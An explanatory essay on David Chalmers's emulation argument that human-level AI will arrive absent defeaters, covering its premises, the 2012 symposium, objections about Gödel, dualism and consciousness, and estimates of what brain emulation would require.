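# Chalmers's emulation argument for human-level AI

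## What the argument says

The emulation argument is an argument that human-level artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive unless something stops it. Its premises are roughly that the human brain is a kind of machine, that people will one day be able to build a working copy of it, and that the copy would be about as intelligent as the original. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) put the argument into numbered steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He meant it to be the first support for a longer argument about what happens once machines become more intelligent than people.

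### Where it came from

The longer argument is 45 years older than Chalmers's paper. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. Good called the result that would follow an "intelligence explosion". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in 1983, and Chalmers uses it only for Good's explosion.

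I. J. Good thought that the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Chalmers suggested instead, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), that copying the brain's physics by brute force could produce human-level AI without much theory, and that the theory could come later, once researchers had a copy to experiment on.

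In the same reply, Chalmers says that as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI lab at Indiana University in the early 1990s, he believed he had thought of the intelligence explosion himself. He later decided that others had probably influenced him; he had certainly come across *Mind Children* (1988), in which Hans Moravec discusses the idea. He argued for the possibility on Australian television in 1996, but worked it out further only after he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York.

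According to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), Chalmers rejected emulation in that talk as the path to superintelligent AI and proposed evolving intelligent programs inside a simulated world instead. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, an account posted the next day, reports that he called brain emulation "not extendible" and simulated evolution "where my money is". This is compatible with what he published a year later, despite appearing to contradict it. In New York he was ranking routes to machines far beyond human level, while the emulation argument only has to reach human level. Chalmers came to prefer emulation for that more limited purpose, and by 2012 he was giving the emulation argument the primary role and a rival argument from evolution a secondary one.

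### The larger argument in brief

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI, which he writes simply as "AI", is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He assumes for the time being that a single measure of intelligence can rank all these systems, and later shows how to do without the assumption. His argument then has three premises:

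- The equivalence premise: there will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
- The extension premise: if human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
- The amplification premise: if AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that if there are no defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war and a decision to stop creating such systems.

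"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these spans to be cautious. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The argument doesn't depend on any of these dates, and a human-level AI built in 2250 would confirm the equivalence premise as well as one built in 2030.

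### The emulation argument, premise by premise

The emulation argument supports the equivalence premise and leaves the other two to arguments of their own. In Chalmers's wording, with a gloss on each step:

1. "The human brain is a machine." By a machine Chalmers means a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways. In this sense every organ of the body appears to be one.
2. "We will have the capacity to emulate this machine (before long)." To emulate a system is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers takes this usage from a 2008 report on brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.
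3. "If we emulate this machine, there will be AI." Intelligence here is wholly a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, and behaviour means the physical outputs a system produces.
4. Conclusion: "Absent defeaters, there will be AI (before long)."

Chalmers stipulates a behavioural measure of intelligence so that he can set aside, for this argument, whether an emulation would understand or experience anything. He thinks the conclusion is interesting either way, because machines that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world.

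The brain of a woman of exactly average intelligence can illustrate what each premise contributes. One day she plans a dinner and argues with her brother about money. If premise one is true, whatever her brain contributes to these activities comes from parts that behave and interact according to laws. Someone who copied the parts and their interactions well enough would therefore have copied everything her brain contributes. But if some non-physical process helped choose her words, even a perfect copy of the physical parts might talk nonsense.

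Premise two is that within centuries, somebody will have the means to record the relevant structure of the human brain and run the result. Chalmers offers two grounds for this. The first is that, in principle, a simulation can follow physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as one likes, and simulating any machine at that scale is a way of emulating it. This reasoning depends on premise one, because it covers the brain only if the brain is a machine. The second is the record of science, in which people steadily get better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. Only the second ground bears on when emulation will be possible, since the first would hold even if it took a hundred thousand years.

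The third premise is that if we emulate a human brain, we will have human-level AI. This is mostly a matter of definition. If someone asks the emulation to plan a dinner, it produces the sort of plan that the woman whose brain it emulates would have produced, because otherwise it would not be an emulation. On the behavioural measure, it is therefore about as intelligent as she is. She is of average intelligence and the system is artificial, so it counts as human-level AI.

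The word "approximate" leaves a small gap in the argument, because a copy of an exactly average brain that lost a little ability in the copying would fall just short of the threshold. Chalmers discusses copying particular people in his 2012 reply, where he sets the tolerance at roughly the level of the brain's own background noise and ordinary fluctuations, so that the copy does what the person might have done. The builders could also copy a cleverer than average brain, which would leave some margin for loss.

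Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a system does not become more intelligent merely by running faster. By the same reasoning, running slower should not make it less intelligent. An emulation that took a week to answer a simple question could then still qualify as human-level AI, which makes premise two easier to satisfy than it sounds. However, Chalmers's remark about transforming the world would not apply to such a slow emulation.

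### From capacity to outcome

The list has a gap, because being able to emulate a brain doesn't guarantee that we will. Chalmers claims only the ability in premise two, but premise three concerns what happens if we actually emulate one.

Chalmers fills the gap with a principle he calls definitional, that systems will manifest their relevant capacities absent defeaters. He explains in a footnote that someone who has the capacity to do a thing, has enough motivation and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. With this principle, the reasoning is valid. We will have the capacity to emulate a brain within centuries. If there are no defeaters, we will also have the motivation and the circumstances, so we will emulate one. By premise three, there will then be human-level AI.

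The principle is slightly too strong for single attempts, because a good surgeon who wants to save a patient, in a well-equipped hospital, sometimes fails anyway. This hardly matters over centuries, since many laboratories would be free to try again.

Defeaters are either motivational or situational, the same division as in the principle. Motivational defeaters arise when people lose interest or when some of them actively prevent the rest from going ahead. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a disaster. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the more likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He once discussed with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of AI at human level or above. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only raise the chance that a foreign power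 built it first.

Chalmers also keeps the notion of a defeater narrow. If it covered anything that could prevent a singularity, he notes, his conclusion would be nearly trivial, because it would amount to the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

Resource limits put pressure on exactly this point. Suppose that in 2300 engineers know precisely how to record and run our average adult's brain, but that running it would take more electricity than the world can generate. Nobody builds the emulation. One can describe the case in two ways:

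- The engineers lack the capacity. Premise two is then false and the argument fails.
- The engineers have the capacity, and the power shortage is a situational defeater. Premise two is then true, the conclusion survives, and there is still no emulation.

Chalmers concedes that the line between bad circumstances and missing capacity is blurry. His example is resource limits, which could fall on either side, but he says the blurriness will not matter much for his purposes. Later in the paper, and again in 2012, he lists resource limits among the situational defeaters.

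Whether a shortage counts as a defeater matters more than Chalmers allows. If every shortage counts, premise two shrinks to the claim that we will know how to emulate a brain given unlimited means, and no failure to build an emulation for lack of means could count against the argument. That comes close to the triviality he wanted to avoid. A fairer test would measure capacity against the resources that a society of the time can normally use. A lasting shortage, like the one in 2300, would then count against premise two, while a war that wrecked the chip factories would be a defeater. If the emulation cost a tenth of the world's income, and the world preferred to spend the money on something else, the obstacle would be motivation. Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to last through many generations of AI+, so he could accept this stricter test with little change to his forecast.

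### Possible, achievable and coming

The distinction between capacity and outcome helps to separate three claims that discussions of the argument often run together:

- Human-level AI is possible in principle.
- We will be able to build human-level AI within centuries.
- We will build human-level AI within centuries, absent defeaters.

Claims about what is feasible are easily confused with claims about what will happen. In the Alignment Forum wiki entry *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, Fabiano introduces the argument as inferring the feasibility of human-level AI from the apparent feasibility of whole brain emulation. He then quotes Chalmers's steps, which end in a claim about what there *will be*. "Feasible" might mean possible in principle or achievable in the coming centuries, but neither meaning matches Chalmers's conclusion.

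Human-level AI is possible in principle if the brain is a machine, simulations can follow physical processes closely enough, and a successful emulation would count as intelligent. This claim doesn't depend on any particular technology or date. It isn't enough to establish Chalmers's conclusion, because many things that break no law of nature will remain out of reach for a very long time.

Chalmers needs the claim about ability, specifically premise two's claim about the ability to emulate *brains*. If engineers reached human-level AI by some other method, the equivalence premise would be true, but not for the reason the emulation argument gives. He concludes that human-level AI will arrive unless defeaters prevent it. Because the link from capacity to outcome is nearly true by definition, this prediction adds very little to the claim about ability, and a critic who has granted premises two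 and three has almost nothing left to dispute.

A forecast that human-level AI will exist goes further than the argument, because it requires an estimate of how likely the defeaters are, which the argument doesn't include. A proof that brain emulation is ten thousand years away would refute the argument but wouldn't show that human-level AI is impossible. A permanent worldwide ban on building AI, if everyone obeyed it, would prevent human-level AI without refuting the argument.

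### The 2012 symposium

Chalmers numbered his premises partly to make opponents say which one they rejected. They soon had the opportunity in a symposium. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, recounts that at the closing party of the 2010 Tucson consciousness conference, he and Chalmers agreed to organize it. With Awret as guest editor, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 contributions in two special issues of commentaries on the paper. Nine of the contributors were academic philosophers and eight were AI researchers; the rest included a neuroscientist, an economist, a physicist and a psychiatrist.

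In his reply, Chalmers sorted the articles by their attitude to an intelligence explosion. About four fully endorsed it as likely, another eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were outright sceptical. This total of 25 excludes an article on consciousness by the philosopher Richard Brown. The figures are weak evidence of expert opinion at large, since the journal had invited many of the authors and others had volunteered. They also concern the whole progression to superintelligence, so they don't measure support for the emulation argument.

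Chalmers complained that only three of the seven outright sceptics engaged his arguments in detail: Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky. McDermott mainly attacked the amplification premise. Bringsjord mainly attacked the step from ordinary AI to AI++, but also argued that AI can never reach human level. Plotnitsky challenged emulation most directly, doubting that any simulation could follow the brain's microphysical processes as closely as Chalmers supposed. Of the other four, the guest editor, Awret, reads the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield as arguing against both premise one and premise two, and thinks the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen seems to reject both as well.

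## Is the brain a machine, and would an emulation of it be intelligent?

Chalmers defends the first premise, that the brain is a machine, in only a few sentences. The body's other organs all appear to be machines in his sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. Physics also supports the premise, because neurons are made of the same matter as everything else. Several well-known arguments against AI seem to contradict the premise, but most of them concern a narrower idea of a machine than his.

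### Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued that a theorem by Kurt Gödel proves that minds are not machines. The theorem is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements. Gödel showed how to construct, inside any consistent system strong enough for simple arithmetic, a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the formula, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove it, so the formula is true.

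Lucas then argues that any machine corresponds to a formal system. A machine has finitely many parts, so its makers can have built only a definite number of assumptions and types of operation into it. Given enough paper, someone could write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules. Whatever the machine could put forward as true would then be a theorem of that system. So there is a formula the machine can never produce as true, although a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. Adding that formula to the machine doesn't help, because there is then another formula the enlarged machine can't produce.

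The argument is weakest where it relies on consistency. Gödel's formula is true only if the system is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that humans might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people withdraw their mistakes, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. He thought it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency on informal grounds.

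That may be a fair description of sensible people, but it doesn't show that they can do what Lucas's argument requires. The woman of average intelligence whose brain the engineers want to copy would have to recognise that a formal system matching her whole brain was consistent before she could see that its Gödel formula was true. Lucas gives no reason to think she could recognise this, and the system would be too long for her to read in a lifetime. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that critics have raised numerous objections, and Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, points out that no proof that thinking is beyond computation has been generally accepted.

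Even a sound version of Lucas's argument would do little to weaken Chalmers's. Lucas grants that a machine might outdo human minds in nearly every respect. He asks whether machines and minds are the same, so a single trivial failure by the machine is enough to show that they differ. Chalmers needs only a copy that is about as intelligent as the original. A copy that planned dinners and quarrelled about money as the woman does would qualify, even if it could not confirm that one enormous formula was true.

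Near the end of his paper, Lucas allows that people might one day construct a mind out of very complicated systems of "valves and relays". He would refuse to call it a machine, because nobody could work out what it would do from knowing its parts, but Chalmers could still call it human-level AI.

### Physics that a computer cannot follow

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the physicist Roger Penrose concluded from the Gödelian argument that human understanding does not consist in following an algorithm. He looked for its source in quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm could reproduce. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus attacked the assumption, common among AI researchers at the time, that thinking means applying explicit rules to symbols. He thought that people mostly cope with everyday situations through skill and a feel for what matters, and that nobody can write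 these out as a list of rules.

Chalmers replies to both Penrose and Dreyfus that his argument does not require an AI to be a classical computer, or a computer of any kind. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system, and Dreyfus allows that it may be one, perhaps a network of simple units that does not work by manipulating symbols. If the brain is a mechanical system, people could build artificial systems that use the same processes.

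Defenders of the emulation argument can answer Dreyfus without giving anything up. An ordinary computer can simulate a network of neuron-like units step by step, using a program that contains rules about the units but none about cooking. An emulation of the woman's brain would be such a network.

Against Penrose, this reply takes away most of the support for premise two. If Penrose is right, no program can simulate the processes that matter, so the engineers would have to build a device in which the same quantum processes actually occur, arranged as they are in the original brain. That is closer to manufacturing a brain than to simulating one. The premise rested partly on the claim that a simulation can follow microphysical processes as closely as one likes, which would now be false for computer simulation. It also rested on scientists' record of simulating biological machines, but they have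 done so largely with programs running on computers.

Chalmers's reply now rests only on a general confidence that engineers can learn to use any physical process that nature uses. That confidence has some basis, since they have learned to use nuclear fission. But it is much weaker support for the claim that human-level AI will arrive by a certain date, even one centuries away. The reply also risks becoming trivial, because anyone who grew a human brain in a tank would be using the right physics. It is therefore a better defense of the possibility of human-level AI than of the emulation argument. Chalmers doesn't expect to need it, since he thinks Penrose is wrong about the brain.

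### Dualism

Chalmers considers dualism perhaps the most important remaining objection. According to the strong version associated with Descartes, some aspects of the mind are non-physical and substantially affect what the brain does. Chalmers concedes that human-level AI may be impossible if nobody could emulate or artificially create these non-physical processes. He finds little evidence for them, but he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

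Chalmers is a dualist, but of a milder kind than the Cartesian. He holds that consciousness involves something beyond the physical facts, which is compatible with the brain always obeying physical law. Even Cartesian dualism would not be enough on its own to defeat the argument. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers recalls an example he published in 1990, about creatures living in a simulated world whose minds run as separate programs outside it. If the creatures looked inside one another's heads, they would find no brain driving their behaviour. They would become Cartesian dualists, and they would be right about their own world, even though their minds were running on a computer.

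So the objection succeeds only if something non-physical influences behaviour in a way that people could neither simulate nor recreate. If the influence followed laws, however strange, a simulation might include those laws too.

### Bringsjord's two arguments

Selmer Bringsjord, the symposium's other contributor who argues for limits on computation, sorts thinkers by the class of problem they can solve. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and unlimited memory. It can work out anything an ordinary computer can, but it can't solve some problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether that program will ever stop. A super-Turing system would be able to solve some of these problems. Bringsjord draws these distinctions in *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation* because he finds it too coarse to say only that intelligence is information processing.

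Bringsjord's main argument in the symposium is about superintelligence. He argues that Turing-level systems can never create super-Turing ones, so a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI will never reach AI++, and one of Chalmers's premises must be false. Chalmers replies that the level of a system's computation is a poor guide to its intelligence. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all be Turing-level systems, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence for such systems. Chalmers adds that the mathematics rules out creating a super-Turing system only when the creator uses nothing but its own resources and digital inputs. An AI that could also manipulate its surroundings might build a super-Turing device from natural processes, if nature contains suitable ones. This dispute is about what happens after human-level AI, whereas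 the emulation argument is only about reaching it.

Bringsjord's secondary argument does threaten the emulation argument. He holds that humans are super-Turing systems and that AI can only be Turing-level, so AI can never reach human level. Chalmers replies that Bringsjord's symposium article gives no argument that humans are super-Turing, and that the Gödelian arguments Bringsjord has used elsewhere fail. He adds that if humans are super-Turing, natural processes must make them so, and AI builders could use those processes too.

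The last reply is the one Chalmers gave to Penrose, and it undermines premise two in the same way. The emulation argument is much stronger if humans are not super-Turing systems. The failure of the Gödelian arguments doesn't prove that humans aren't such systems, but it removes the main reason for thinking they are.

### Behaviour as the measure

Premise three, that an emulated human brain would be human-level AI, faces a different kind of objection. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for shuffling symbols. His answers are good, but because he knows no Chinese, he understands neither them nor the questions. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle extended the point to simulated brains by imagining a man who opens and shuts valves in a system of water pipes so that the flow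 copies the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. In Searle's view, there is still no understanding of Chinese anywhere in the system.

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. It would talk like a person, but Block thought it was about as intelligent as a toaster.

Chalmers mentions Searle and Block together, but Block's machine is a poor model of an emulation. It reproduces a person's words without any of the processes that led to them, whereas an emulation simulates those processes. His example suggests that behaviour alone is too weak a test of intelligence in general, but Searle's water pipes are a harder case for the emulation argument.

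Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, which sets both objections aside without refuting them. Measuring it this way also makes premise three almost impossible to refute. If engineers scan the woman's brain and run the result, and it babbles, they have failed to emulate her brain, so the babbling doesn't show that an emulation can be unintelligent. Only a small loss of ability in the copying could count against the premise.

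The drawback is that the argument then depends almost entirely on premise two. People must be able to simulate neurons so well that the whole system behaves like a person, not just simulate a great many of them.

Someone who objects that a copy would lack some human quality has to say whether that quality affects behaviour. If it does, a copy that fails to reproduce its effects is not an emulation, so the objection is to premise two. If it doesn't, its absence doesn't affect the argument, however much it might matter to the copy or to someone hoping to live on as one. In the Alignment Forum wiki, Fabiano suggests that the most debated premise may be that an emulation could be conscious, or else that human intelligence doesn't depend on consciousness. By this test, Chalmers's argument has no premise that an emulation could be conscious, and whether intelligence depends on consciousness matters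 only as far as it affects what people do.

### Would it be conscious?

Chalmers thinks that a good enough emulation would be conscious. He considers a functional isomorph of a brain, a system whose parts have the same input-output behaviour and the same connections as the brain's own parts. To argue that it would be conscious, he imagines surgeons gradually turning a woman's brain into one. They replace one neuron with a silicon device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, then replace another, and so on until no neurons are left. At every stage she behaves as she would have otherwise, and if asked, she says that she is conscious.

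As parts of the woman's brain are replaced, her experience might vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay as it was. Chalmers finds sudden disappearance hard to believe, because the replacement that causes it can always be divided into smaller steps. Either her experience then fades over those steps, or replacing some tiny component, perhaps only part of a neuron, instantly ends a rich conscious life. He finds fading nearly as odd. Halfway through, the woman might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. She would be reasoning normally but be badly wrong about her own experience. He concludes that her consciousness most probably stays throughout, and that what matters for consciousness is how a system is organised, whatever its material.

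This argument is persuasive but not a proof, and Chalmers said in 2012 that such fading would be strange but not logically impossible. The engineers chose the silicon parts because they would produce the same words as the woman's neurons, so her assurance that nothing has changed is poor evidence. A defender of Chalmers can answer that neurons produce everyone else's assurances in much the same way.

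Chalmers republished this discussion as a book chapter, *Mind Uploading* (2014), and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci wrote the reply that follows it. Chalmers notes that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer. He thinks consciousness is like the computer, so simulating it would produce real consciousness. Pigliucci takes consciousness to be a biological phenomenon, which would mean that simulating it no more produces consciousness than simulating rain makes anything wet.

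The neuroscientist Anil Seth gave the biological view a fuller defence in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). A computer's program can be separated from the hardware that runs it. Seth argues that brains have no such clean division, and that much of what they do is closely connected with keeping a body alive. If consciousness depends on life in this way, even a very detailed simulation of a brain might have no experiences.

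Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, points out that which side one takes depends on one's theory of consciousness. Some philosophers hold that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. Others hold that it is conscious when it is available to many mental processes at once, such as reasoning and speech. An emulation could meet either condition. Block instead ties consciousness to the brain's particular electrical and chemical machinery, and part of his evidence comes from a memory experiment. People glimpse twelve letters in three rows of four. If a cue then picks out one row, they can report three or four of its letters, whichever row it is. Without a cue, they can report only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw the whole array, although most of it was never available for report, so consciousness cannot consist in availability.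 Other researchers dispute this reading, and Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory remains a serious possibility.

Suppose that it is true, and that an emulation of the woman would feel nothing. The emulation argument survives, because the emulation would still produce her dinner plan. Mandelbaum raises the difficulty that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy without feelings might have no motives, and perhaps no beliefs, and would then just sit there. But that copy would not be behaving like the woman. Her feeling of hunger accompanies physical events in her brain, and those events send her to the kitchen. If a simulation reproduces their effects, the copy will make dinner whether or not it feels hunger. If the simulation leaves them out, the builders have copied too little of her brain, and the fault lies with premise two.

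### Understanding, bodies and culture

As Chalmers reads them, three of the symposium's sceptics feared that AI would leave out something essential to human intelligence: understanding for Susan Greenfield, embodiment for Francis Heylighen and culture for the psychiatrist Chris Nunn. Chalmers replies that he never equated intelligence with information processing. Anyone who equates it with understanding can restate the argument in those terms, and emulation will still be a reason to expect AI with human-level understanding. Searle would not accept that unless understanding meant something that shows in behaviour. Builders could also give the AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate the brain's physical and cultural surroundings along with the brain, though Chalmers admits that the simulation might take more resources.

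These replies are stronger for emulation than for AI in general, because the engineers are copying an adult who has already spent decades with a body, a family and a language. What her culture taught her has left traces in her brain. The copy would still need something to see and someone to talk to. Mandelbaum, a critic of brain emulation, considers this a small obstacle for anyone who has already managed to copy the brain.

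Awret, the guest editor, says that Greenfield and Heylighen reject premises one and two, while Chalmers complains that they hardly engage his argument. Both can be right, because someone can deny a premise without answering the reasons for it. Awret reports that Greenfield calls the brain non-computational and considers replacing neurons one by one conceivable but, in reality, a meaningless and unhelpful scenario. Heylighen, he says, thinks the brain does more than crunch symbols and is inseparable from its immediate environment. None of this contradicts premise one in Chalmers's sense, because a machine need not be a computer and can depend heavily on its surroundings. These doubts are stronger objections to premise two. If the brain is non-computational, a computer cannot emulate it, and if its intelligence depends on a constant exchange with the world, engineers will have to build more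 than an emulated brain.

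## Will we be able to emulate a human brain?

Chalmers gives two reasons for premise two. The first is that computers can simulate physics as closely as one likes, but this shows at most that emulation is possible. His timetable of centuries therefore has to rest on the second reason, the progress of science.

### What physics permits

The claim about physics rests on the physical Church-Turing thesis. The original Church-Turing thesis, from the 1930s, is that a Turing machine could work out anything a person could by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. The physical version, which Sandberg and Bostrom explain in their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute. If the brain's activity is such a function, a computer could in principle compute it.

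Voltages and chemical concentrations vary smoothly, whereas a computer uses a limited number of digits and separate time steps. Programmers can shrink the error by using more digits and shorter steps, which is how a simulation can come "arbitrarily" close. Nobody has proved the physical thesis. The main evidence for it is that physicists routinely compute the consequences of known laws. A brain process of the kind Penrose proposes would refute the thesis.

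Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't limit how long a computation takes. To simulate a group of quantum particles with two possible states each, an ordinary computer may have to store twice as many numbers each time a particle is added. For 300 particles, that is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that the thesis doesn't show that brain emulation is feasible. They also point out that a simulation needs a starting state, so simulating a brain at the quantum level would require first scanning it at that level. They suspect that the scanning would be a bigger obstacle than the computing.

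### Chaos

The roadmap defines simulation strictly. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t, I(t) its input and O(t) its output. The brain's next state is x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and almost the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its state also changes by the same rule f.

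By this definition, nobody can simulate a chaotic system, because even a tiny difference in the starting state grows until the outputs no longer match. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a whole brain very plausibly does. If engineers started a copy of a woman's brain on Monday and fed it everything she saw and heard, she and the copy might choose different dinners by Friday.

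But the woman's own brain is noisy, and if she could live the same week twice, she might cook lamb the second time. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. Chalmers later set a tolerance close to this one. Climate models succeed in a similar way, because they produce realistic storms about as often as real ones occur, even though they can't forecast the weather on a particular day in 2060.

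Chalmers uses that tolerance to answer Plotnitsky, who suggests that an exact copy of a human being might require rerunning the history of the universe. Human-level AI requires only a copy that chooses between fish and lamb about as sensibly as the woman does. This looser standard assumes that the errors are random, so that they would largely cancel out across billions of synapses, the junctions between neurons. If the engineers made every excitatory synapse slightly too strong, the errors would add up, and the copy might have seizures.

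### How much detail?

Emulating a brain within centuries is realistic only if engineers can ignore most of what happens in it. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation, which means that large-scale events don't depend on the details of much smaller ones. Computers have scale separation, so a programmer can predict what a chip will calculate without following the electric currents inside it, but turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. In the brain, the separation might occur at the synapse, where a simple rule about signal strength could replace the chemistry, or at a smaller scale, between individual molecules and their overall concentrations.

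Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if there were no scale below which a model could leave out the brain's details. They cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed. This suggests that a model has to include individual neurons, but it isn't evidence that individual molecules matter.

The roadmap estimates how much memory and processing power emulating a human brain would require at different levels of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces the processing estimates for the first three levels. The table shows these alongside the roadmap's memory estimates, and its last column shows how long a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take to simulate one second of brain activity.

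| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second for real time | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | Connections and the firing of each neuron | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 1 second |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | Nearly 3 hours |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of about 100 chemicals in each small compartment | 1 million | 10²⁵ | Nearly 4 months |
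| Single molecules | Type, position and velocity of 10²⁵ molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | At least 10⁴⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁴ years |

The processing figure for single molecules is based on time steps of a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), which is typical for molecular simulations, and only one operation per molecule at each step. The actual processing required would be higher.

El Capitan, the American supercomputer that led the world ranking in late 2025, performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard test. In theory, that is enough to simulate a human brain in real time at the level of spiking neurons. The largest AI data centres of 2026 reach roughly 10²¹ at the lower precision that AI uses, so one of them would need about ten seconds to simulate each second of brain activity at the level of electrophysiology, and nearly three hours at the level of the metabolome. Running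 this slowly would not disqualify an emulation, since Chalmers's measure of intelligence does not include speed. At the level of single molecules, even a computer a trillion times faster than the one in the table would take three centuries to simulate one second.

Computing has progressed more slowly than the roadmap's more optimistic projection, in which $1 million would buy enough processing power for the spiking model by 2019. Its cautious projection was 2042. A difference of a few decades matters little to Chalmers's premise, which allows for centuries, but it could matter a great deal whether an emulation has to model single molecules or only chemical concentrations.

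In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and the metabolome. Two thought that emulations might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes, at least at first. The poll is weak evidence, since people who attend a workshop on brain emulation may well be optimistic about it.

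### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum questions whether copying a brain's connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them, would capture enough detail to copy a mind. The map leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons behave. A neuromodulator can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, neuromodulators can affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can put a person to sleep or cause hallucinations within minutes, probably without changing the connectome. The map also leaves out hormones such as testosterone, which affect behaviour too.

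This refutes the idea that a wiring diagram is enough, but it is less damaging to premise two, because Chalmers never limits emulation to wiring. Mandelbaum also argues that each step down to finer detail requires more information, until copying the brain molecule by molecule becomes unfeasible even in the fairly distant future. But the examples are chemicals whose effects may depend mostly on their concentration in a region. A model at the level of the metabolome would include such concentrations and need about ten million times the processing power of the spiking model. That puts emulation much further away, but it doesn't require engineers to model single molecules.

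### Plasticity, complexity and self-knowledge

Susan Greenfield objects that neurons are not fixed components, because they keep adapting to new situations. Chalmers replies that a simulation can include the adaptation and the chemical machinery behind it, and that the extra detail is a difference of degree. He is right in principle, although the table shows that such a difference can be large.

The emulation argument also requires plasticity. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation of a particular person, which would keep most of that person's memories and skills, from a generic one, which would have the full range of human behaviour and the capacity to learn. Human-level AI requires only the generic kind. But a generic brain with no learned connections would start out like a newborn, so its builders would have to emulate learning accurately and then educate it. If they copied an adult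 instead, they could skip the education, but a copy that couldn't learn would forget each question soon after answering it.

Plotnitsky's more general objection is that the brain may be too complex to emulate before long. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith later made a fuller case of this kind in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that the brain and body form a complex system whose elements and interactions keep changing and whose behaviour depends on a context without fixed limits, so equations that fit the system's past may not fit its future. They conclude that nobody can model human intelligence well enough to reproduce it in a computer.

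Landgrebe and Smith's argument is strong against equations for a whole mind. When a person learns a new recipe, her brain changes, and a formula that described her cooking last year may no longer apply. But an emulator needs rules for the brain's parts, and her synapses changed by the same chemistry that governed them before. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a neuron is a living cell, and so also a complex system that simple rules will fail to describe. The engineers would then have to model a lower level, where the laws are more dependable but the simulation may need more computing power than they have. The dispute therefore depends on scale separation, which is whether simple rules can describe neurons without the detail beneath them, and philosophical argument can't settle that.

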